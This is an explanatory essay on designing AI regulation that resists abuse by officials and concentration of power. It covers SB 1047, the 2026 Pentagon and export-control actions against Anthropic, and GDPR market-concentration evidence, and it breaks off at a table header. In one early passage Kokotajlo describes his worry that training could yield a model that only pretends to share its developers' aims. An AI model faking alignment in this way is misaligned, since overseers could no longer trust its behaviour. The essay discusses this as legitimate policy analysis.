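# Designing AI regulation that resists abuse by officials and does not concentrate power in a few companies

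## The two tests and where they came from

AI regulation is the set of laws, agencies and procedures governments use to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. It can go wrong in two ways that have little to do with the technology. Officials can use a new power for purposes lawmakers never intended, and a new rule can strengthen a handful of large companies. Some people who work on AI policy therefore want any proposed rule to pass two tests. The abuse test is whether officials could use the rule for anything other than its stated purpose. The concentration test is whether the rule would strengthen a few companies against their rivals, their customers or the public.

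"Abuse" in this debate means abuse of regulatory power, which is a separate problem from misuse of AI. An official who uses a safety agency to punish a critic abuses regulation, whereas a terrorist who gets a model's help in designing a pathogen misuses AI. Dean Ball, the policy analyst from whom most of the abuse argument comes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that catastrophic misuse is obviously a real threat and that developers bear some responsibility for preventing it, though he has doubts about the means.

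### What frontier developers do, and why so little of it is public

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, the company runs enormous amounts of data through a neural network on a large cluster of chips and repeatedly adjusts the network until it performs well. The company doesn't program the model's abilities directly, so it finds out what the model can do by testing it. Its staff usually learn of a new ability before outsiders do.

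They have reasons to keep it to themselves, since rivals and foreign governments could copy their methods. Ball does not want everything inside these companies to become public either, because he thinks their intellectual property matters to national security and that forced sharing would undermine the incentive to create it. In an October 2024 article for Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the most advanced research increasingly happens inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that these companies, in a break with the past, rarely publish it.

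Kokotajlo gave an example in an interview the two men recorded later that year, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. He would tell colleagues in the OpenAI cafeteria that he worried the company's training methods might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Some took this seriously, some thought they had an answer, and some found it silly. He wanted academics to be able to join that argument, but they could not because they did not know it was happening.

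Ball also expected secrecy to grow inside the companies, as tighter security split staff into compartments and fewer employees knew what their colleagues were building. By June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he was arguing that the most consequential decisions would increasingly come before any public release, when a company starts using a new model internally. A rule that takes effect only on release would not cover those decisions.

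### The ladder from disclosure to licensing

It helps to picture the tools of regulation as a ladder on which each higher rung gives an authority more power over the company.

Disclosure is at the bottom of the scale. A transparency rule requires a company to reveal specified information but doesn't give any authority the power to approve the product. Registration requires the company to tell an authority that it, or its model, exists. President Biden's October 2023 executive order combined elements of both by introducing reporting requirements for models trained with more computing power than any before them. A Lawfare essay written soon after the order described it as a welcome first step but criticized the fact that an apartment building got more public oversight than a frontier model.

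An audit goes further, since an outsider enters the company and compares what it does with what it claims or with some external standard. In pre-release review, a government examines a model before the public gets it, whether or not the government may forbid the release. Licensing is the strictest option, because the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The licence can cover releasing a model, training one, or even buying the computing power to train one. Ball sketched that last version for 80,000 Hours as the policy that would follow if one really feared an AI escaping human control, though he rejects both the fear and the policy. Governments would have to watch all the world's large computing facilities and treat computing power like uranium.

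Liability, the right of injured people to sue, is separate from the ladder and needs no regulator. It usually applies after the harm, but the prospect of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand.

The rungs overlap more in practice than this suggests. One popular proposal is the independent verification organisation, a private body that checks a developer's safety claims under a scheme set by law. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, pointed out that such bodies need licences of their own, access to companies' private systems, and authority to demand information and withdraw certificates. An audit scheme of this kind, though it looks mild, therefore includes a licensing scheme for the auditors.

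### The fight over SB 1047

The search for rules that could pass both tests grew out of a dispute over SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California legislature in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have exposed their developers to liability, required them to be able to shut a model down, and protected employees who reported dangers. The original plan also included a state body to oversee frontier developers. The bill drew international attention, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September.

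Ball started writing against the bill in February, about a day after the first text appeared, in a piece titled "California's effort to strangle AI". The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat, summarised his view at the time as that the bill was "simplistic" and resembled a ban on making any computer that someone could use for very bad things. By the end, after amendments, he saw a plausible case for the bill and was, as he later put it, moderately opposed. He still thought the liability provisions were premature and the computing threshold was likely to become outdated. He never much minded the shutdown requirement, which enraged many other opponents.

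Ball's most relevant objection here concerned the oversight body. He expected AI to threaten the jobs of teachers, actors, therapists and others, and he expected their organisations to fight back with every power the government had, including an office that lawmakers had set up to prevent catastrophes. In the 80,000 Hours interview he warned of "a centralised government regulator being repurposed" for ends unrelated to frontier safety. He said that society might well want to protect those jobs, but should then decide to do so deliberately instead of letting it happen through an agency with another job. This is his clearest statement of the abuse test, but it is a prediction about interest groups, and California never tested it because the bill died.

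Kokotajlo supported SB 1047. He had left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He risked losing equity worth millions of dollars by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, but OpenAI changed the policy after a public outcry and he kept the equity. He and Ball disagreed about the bill both before and after the veto, but in private conversation they found that they agreed about much else.

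### What they agreed on

Their article, published about two weeks after the veto, begins with a complaint about unequal access to information. Every frontier company had said that democratic deliberation should settle AI policy, and Ball and Kokotajlo answered that people cannot deliberate about something they cannot see. A misinformed public might pass a harmful law, or fail to pass one when it should. Companies might also build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, with only their own staff and perhaps top US government officials aware of them. Ball and Kokotajlo called this "a power imbalance that is fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

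They liked transparency because it was "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support. Their proposal would give no official the power to approve or reject anything. Companies would announce major new capabilities and publish both how they intend their models to behave and their arguments that a model is safe. Employees who report violations would be protected.

Ball and Kokotajlo were blunter in the interview about the power they feared. Ball predicted that within four years he would be able to start 10,000 capable AI agents from his laptop, cheaply. Kokotajlo doubted it for political reasons. He said the agents might exist, but inside a complex of company, government and military that had no need to sell access to them. He reasoned that because a training run costs billions of dollars and produces something its owner can copy for almost nothing, whoever controls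 one computing cluster controls a huge workforce of artificial minds. He thought the most likely outcome was a giant company joined to the executive branch. Past dictators depended on soldiers who belonged to the society they policed and did not always obey. If researchers solved the technical problem of making AI systems follow orders, the people at the top of such a complex would not face even that check.

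Ball disputed some specifics but shared the fear. He had defended open-weight models because of it. The trained parameters of these models are published so that anyone can run or modify them, and if powerful models are widely available, no single office can withhold them. Kokotajlo had once opposed releasing the most advanced systems this way but had since warmed to it, for much the same reason.

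Ball then gave a warning that counts against most regulation. A regulated company and its regulators have to deal with each other constantly and, he said, end up at the same cocktail parties and in the same chat groups. This can be called regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, but Ball regarded it as a social fact that comes with any regulation. Regulators also influence the companies. He thought it impossible that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would still argue for friendship with China if Washington regulated OpenAI.

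That example is weak support for Ball's argument, because Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, had described Altman's change of tone on China as something that had already happened, and the United States had no licensing regime for frontier models at the time. OpenAI had also put a former head of the National Security Agency on its board without any law requiring it. Companies evidently move toward the state for their own reasons, and Ball conceded that they would always be part of American power. Relations since then have not always been close. By June 2026 the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the dispute was in court. This leaves Ball with the narrower argument that regulation adds to an existing pull toward the state.

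### Where they still differed

Kokotajlo wanted rules that move decisions about frontier AI away from companies and toward "the government and the people". He thought that if lawmakers would mandate only one thing, it should be transparency. He also saw the four measures as a first step toward stronger rules, because a society that knows what is happening can regulate more competently later. Ball thought the industry should largely govern itself for the next few years, with disclosure improving everyone's incentives, so the same four measures were nearly all the regulation he wanted for now.

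One of the three underlying disagreements was about how far to trust the companies. Kokotajlo argued that people racing to beat competitors convince themselves that moving fast is safe, so their judgment about risk is unreliable. Ball considered the companies "pretty responsible actors" but added that his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not determine public policy.

Another question was whether developers can fix safety problems as they appear. Kokotajlo compared the situation to SpaceX, which can let an unmanned test rocket explode and learn from the failure but cannot do that with a crewed flight. He believed AI companies would soon face stakes like those of a crewed flight while still relying on learning from failures. Ball leaned toward thinking that developers could handle problems as they arose, but he admitted he did not know and said Kokotajlo had made the best case he had heard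 against that view.

They disagreed most plainly about the role of the state. Labenz asked why an outsider, perhaps a government agency, should not go into the companies and inspect the training process. Kokotajlo agreed at once that one should. Ball also wanted outside checks, but from private institutions, which he compared to the insurance markets that grew up around merchant shipping. He predicted that government inspectors would produce an AI that never said anything offensive but might still kill everyone. Kokotajlo granted that governments had botched many things and said he favoured them only for lack of a better option.

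Kokotajlo cares intensely about concentrated power, but he would accept some risk of official abuse to take decisions away from the companies. So the requirement that regulation always resist abuse by officials comes mostly from Ball.

Ball has changed jobs since then. He worked in the White House for five months in 2025 and was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He started in July, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks movement between government and industry. He is still affiliated with his former think tank as a non-resident fellow.

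He has said he will keep writing independently. He argued against SB 1047 and for transparency well over a year before he took the job, so the job cannot explain those positions. Still, light regulation suits his new employer, and readers should consider that when they read his later statements. He made a similar point about himself in 2024, when he worked at a Washington think tank: "I'm part of the system too."

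### Turning the reasons into tests

The two tests are a reconstruction, since neither the Time article nor the joint interview sets them out. The abuse test summarizes Ball's fear that a regulator could be repurposed. The concentration test summarizes a fear both men voiced, that power would gather in a few companies and the officials close to them.

Pairing the two tests has a basis in political theory. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrowed the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while state and society balance each other. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state might gain so much power to watch and control people that it becomes despotic, or private actors with AI might become so much more powerful than the state that it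 loses its legitimacy. A reform that guards against only one of these dangers can hasten the other.

Neither test is much use on a bill until it is broken into questions that someone can answer from the text and the procedures around it. For the abuse test, these are the main ones:

- How much discretion do officials have? A duty to publish a named document by a certain date leaves them little. A duty to avoid "unreasonable" risk leaves them a lot, because whoever enforces it decides what the word means. Ball described the European Union's AI Act as 110 pages of telling companies to do a good job.
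- How much of the process is secret? Outsiders cannot object to a decision they never hear about. In 2026 Ball was alarmed by a federal programme of voluntary testing before release, with classified details and intelligence agencies mostly in charge. His own preferred model has a related weakness. He would like private bodies to supervise developers roughly as examiners supervise banks, and he describes American bank supervision as "super secretive by design".
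- Who can review a decision, and how quickly? A company that wins in court after a year may have lost its customers by then. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies still has few clear limits.

For the concentration test:

- What does compliance cost a newcomer? A fixed cost weighs most on the smallest firm. Kokotajlo thought that one paragraph would do as the safety argument for a model like GPT-4, and that the document should grow only as models became more dangerous. A rule on those lines would cost a small entrant little.
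- Who writes the standard? When officials do not know what they want, they ask the companies, and the companies with large policy staffs have answers ready. The Time proposal is exposed here as well, since a developer would report a major new capability "as measured by the lab's own safety plan".
- Who gains exclusive access? If buying large amounts of computing power required a licence, everyone without one would be shut out. When 80,000 Hours' Rob Wiblin remarked that such a scheme would make the concentration of power much worse, Ball agreed. Information counts too: a briefing for officials alone leaves the public as ignorant as before.

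Because these questions apply only to measures, a legislature that does nothing passes both tests, while the secrecy that troubled Ball and Kokotajlo continues. A good answer to one question can also make a good answer to the other harder to achieve. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists the effect on concentration of power as one of seven factors in designing AI policy, and gives the example of a measure that makes enforcement harder by decentralising the industry.

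Government capacity is the most awkward case. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) share Ball's wish to avoid overregulation in the short term, but they would use the time to build the government's ability to act, through reporting duties and powers to gather information. An informed, well-staffed agency will be very valuable if the danger turns out to be serious, but it is also the kind of agency that Ball expected other interest groups to try to take over.

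## How officials can turn regulatory powers to other ends

Ball's warning about SB 1047 concerned an office that did not exist, but in 2026 the US government twice used existing powers against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In early March the Department of War formally labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In June the Department of Commerce required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both off the market almost immediately. Officials cited national security both times.

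### How the abuse works

Legislatures rarely know what the next threat will look like, so they give officials broad power to act against a "risk" and let them judge what counts as one. An official can then use that power on a single company. An order to one company meets less opposition than a rule for a whole industry, because it has only one opponent, whose competitors may benefit from it. Agencies also usually have to publish and defend industry-wide rules.

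The official also keeps the reasons secret, or gives a conclusion without the evidence. The official often has a respectable excuse, because publishing the details of a security flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it. But the company can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about, and outsiders can't tell a sound decision from a spiteful one.

The order hurts the company immediately, as customers switch suppliers and investors start asking questions. A court takes weeks to consider even an emergency request and may take years to finish, so many companies would rather negotiate than sue. The official can then offer to withdraw the order in exchange for promises that no law required. Once the company has agreed, hardly anyone has a reason to challenge those promises.

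An honest official who feared a model was dangerous could take every one of these steps, so motive is hard to prove. This is a reason to judge a power by what a worse official could do with it.

### The Pentagon designation

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War had its own version, Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. For a long time the Department did not seem to object to these limits. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they applied, after 18 months of vetting. In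 July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, officials asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording.

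Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

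Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum on the designation, dated March 2. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and the company received notice on March 4. That same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

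The government argues that an army cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations its tools may serve. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an operational veto. As evidence, he later cited a December meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders told officials they would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. He also had a technical worry that Anthropic could slip a change past testers, because it trains each new version of Claude and nobody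 can fully inspect a neural network.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, defended this reasoning after Lin ruled against it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the maker of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

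Anthropic replied that it has no way to see, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it on classified systems, and that the Department tests every new version before approving it. Amodei had told officials that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. He had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. Everyone, including Lin, agreed that the Department was free to stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about the label and the boycott.

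Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies had stopped using Claude or started to phase it out. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In response, the government cited news reports of the company's growth in April and June. Lin gave the reports little weight because she had blocked the measures by then.

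### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the difference between them decided the litigation. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Before using it, the Secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do and must tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lists similar acts but includes "manipulate" and covers conduct by any person. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

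In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that the ban seemed "designed to punish" the company (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). Under the injunction, the Department could still lawfully choose other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

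On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. This left one designation blocked and the other in force, though Hegseth had made both on the same day and largely for the same reasons.

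In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Most of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology in a post, and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time she ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. It had also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left "trust" as the only thing that distinguished Anthropic from its competitors.

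She also held that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer before they acted, since nothing in the record showed real urgency. She read Section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms, and she found no sign that officials had considered a milder measure. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She did rule for the government on the claim that the president had exceeded his authority. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

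Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that under the 2018 Act a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't be expected to stay on old ones. The majority found that the lack of advance notice did no harm, because the company received the government's evidence on March 19 and could respond before Hegseth rejected its request for reconsideration in June. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

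Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress had deceptive acts in mind. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) had quoted her in May telling the lawyers that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness". In her dissent she also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept whatever the Secretary demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes much the same complaint, that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to pressure contractors.

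The two rulings contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The judges disagreed mainly about why the Department acted. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while Katsas and Rao thought it was responding to a failed negotiation. One federal court has therefore found unlawful retaliation, but the courts are divided on the question.

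Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court takes the case, the designation under the 2018 Act stands. Anthropic has been under that designation for nine months, despite winning a complete judgment against the other label.

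The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Ball among the signatories of a March brief supporting Anthropic, about four months before he started at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in a personal capacity.

### The letter that took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, went only to a limited group. Fable 5 was for everyone and is built on Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep those abilities out of reach. Within days researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. On Friday June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or inside the United States. Anthropic could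 not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched both models off for everybody. (It can do this on a commercial service that it runs itself. What it told the courts in the Pentagon case was that it can't reach copies on classified systems.)

The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken warnings seriously, although the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI. The official said that during a flurry of calls, Anthropic claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People across the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that the company could have avoided export controls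 by engaging properly, and officials said the experience had damaged their trust in it.

A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call included only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no technical details. The company said publicly that it had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak, and that the demonstration turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Both accounts of the phone calls rest on unnamed people with an interest in the matter, and Commerce never published the letter.

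In June, before the legal basis became clearer in July, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* inferred that Lutnick was most likely using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. But Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it barred every foreign national from models that no export control had previously covered.

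Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, then answered questions about the letter at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

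Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, after two and a half weeks of negotiation. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 returned on July 1, at first with reduced usage limits.

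Fixing a jailbreak is obviously related to the government's stated worry. Helping to write standards for future models is much less related, and reporting malicious activity creates a lasting relationship with the government that no AI statute required. These may all be good things for Anthropic to do, but it agreed to them while its best product was off the market. Because the episode ended in a deal within three weeks, no judge had to decide whether the 2018 Act allows such an order.

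Much of the rest is speculation. Some commentators suspected that officials singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and Just Security reported the suspicion without endorsing it. Anonymous sources said the government feared that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. Some facts in Lin's order also weigh against the idea of a government-wide vendetta. In April, senior White House officials had friendly talks with Amodei about working together on an earlier Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Lin treated this as evidence that the Department of War did not really fear Anthropic. It is also evidence that much of the government bore the company no grudge.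 No court has found an improper motive behind the June letter, and the public record is about as consistent with a clumsy response to a real fear as it is with revenge.

### Would an AI statute have made this easier?

None of these laws was an AI safety law. Congress wrote the supply-chain statutes to keep saboteurs out of government systems, and the export-control statute to govern trade in technology with both civilian and military uses. Both cases show that officials will stretch a general power to reach a single AI company. People who cite these episodes against a new AI regulator have not shown that an AI statute would have helped the officials, who acted without one.

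The 2026 events also look rather different from Ball's prediction that threatened professions would take over a safety agency. Senior political appointees were in charge, reacting to a contract dispute and a jailbreak, and there is no sign that a union or professional body was involved. The events strengthen his general point that officials put powers to new uses, but his specific prediction has not come true so far.

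The litigation gives some reason to think that new AI law could add significant danger, even though an official who wants to hurt a company already has many powers to use. The Department of War had to describe a dispute over contract terms as something like sabotage, and it lost in California partly because the description did not fit. Under a statute that let an official block any model posing an "unreasonable risk", it would not have had to strain the description this way. Existing powers fit AI badly, which gives companies some protection that a broad AI law would remove.

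A narrow law might be harder for officials to turn to other ends. The Pentagon case is close to an experiment on this point, since Secretary Hegseth acted against the same company on the same day under two definitions and lost under the one that requires an adversary. The comparison is imperfect because different judges heard the two cases, and the Washington majority deferred much more to the Department on national security. Still, that majority made a point of accepting Lin's reading of the narrower text. A few words in a definition seem to have made a large difference to what Hegseth could lawfully do.

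Procedural safeguards worked less well. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees mentioned none, and the designation went ahead until a judge stopped it. Under the 2018 Act, he skipped advance notice by claiming urgency, in a single sentence according to Anthropic's petition, and the court held that any error was harmless. A duty to give notice or reasons protects a company only if an official who ignores it faces a consequence, such as having the order voided.

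### Whether a statute could replace improvised orders

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the June letter, that the trouble came from having too little AI law. Just Security argued that unless the government is willing to consider wider safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but to issue one-off private directives. On this view, a company in a country without an AI statute is still exposed to regulation by whichever official has a usable power. A narrow statute could specify what evidence justifies stopping a release, who has to agree, and how soon the company gets reasons and a hearing. Officials would then have a proper procedure for real emergencies and less excuse to improvise.

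Anthropic asked for roughly this on the day its models went offline. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that the letter did not meet that standard. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now comes in private letters to individual companies instead of in rules that apply to all of them. Kessler was unpersuaded. He expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

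The displacement argument seems right to me about the June letter, but it depends on a clause that legislators could easily leave out.

A new law normally leaves existing laws in force. Unless Congress makes the AI statute the government's only way to stop a release, the Commerce Department can still use its letters to stop one and will gain the statute as a second option.

The June executive order calls for developers to share new models with the government voluntarily before release. At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Companies can see from the voluntary programme what officials want, and the export-control power makes it risky to refuse. A modest statute could work the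 same way if it left that power unchanged.

Congress may also be reluctant to restrict the government. If a model gave foreign hackers a serious new weapon, few legislators would want to have forbidden the fastest way to cut off their access. They would probably add an exception for urgent threats to national security, but Hegseth claimed urgency when he skipped the notice that the 2018 Act required. The exception would need a short time limit and quick review by a judge to be much of an improvement.

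The Pentagon dispute is harder to fix this way, because the government was acting as a customer. A law about which models companies may release would not have applied to a dispute over how the Department could use a model it had already bought. The remedy is to narrow the procurement law, for instance by adding the word "adversary" to the 2018 Act's definition. The full D.C. Circuit could achieve nearly the same result without Congress if it rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading.

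## How rules can favour the largest companies

A rule can strengthen the largest AI companies even when every official who applies it is honest. Compliance may cost each company roughly the same amount, which hurts small ones most, or large companies may persuade lawmakers to write the rule they want. These two problems need different remedies, although critics of regulation often treat them as one by calling any rule a "moat". For example, exempting small companies lowers their compliance costs but doesn't reduce large companies' influence over lawmakers.

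### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small company

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, write up the results and employ people to deal with the regulator, at a hypothetical cost of 5 million dollars a year, whatever the developer's size. A company with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance and hardly notice. A company with 200 million would spend 2.5%, and one with 10 million would spend 50%. Costs that high would probably lead the smallest companies to sell themselves to larger ones, leave the market or never start.

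Rules can favour the largest companies when compliance costs do not depend on the size of the business. Many proposals for regulating AI attach duties to the model, so a model with a thousand users needs the same tests as one with a billion. Lawyers also take about as long to read a statute for a small client as for a large one. Some other compliance costs do grow with the business. For example, if a law makes companies answer every user's complaint, a company with few users has few complaints to answer.

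Revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer can afford. A start-up trying to compete at the frontier may earn almost nothing but have raised a billion dollars from investors, so it could easily pay the 5 million. A university group that publishes a model may have neither revenue nor investors.

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the results:

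HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which makes large companies count for more. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest can't afford to comply with a rule and leaves, and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, their shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 and the index rises to about 3,580. Under the guidelines that American regulators adopted in 2010, a market above 2,500 was "highly concentrated", and a merger that added 100 points could attract scrutiny.

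The HHI doesn't capture some losses. It stays the same if every company loses a fifth of its business, because market shares don't change. It also stays the same if compliance costs deter a new company from entering the market, although that may be the most important loss in a young industry.

### What happened when Europe regulated personal data

There is little evidence yet on whether AI laws favour the largest companies, because the laws are so new. The best-measured parallel is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers any company that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based, and fines can reach 4% of global revenue.

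Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. These relationships are unusually easy to observe because a visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly. The researchers repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

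A week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.5. Three quarters of the cut came within two days of the deadline, so coincidence is unlikely. Sites mostly kept the big vendors. Those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The equivalent figure for Facebook in social media was 87.2%.

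| Market | HHI before the GDPR | HHI one week after | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
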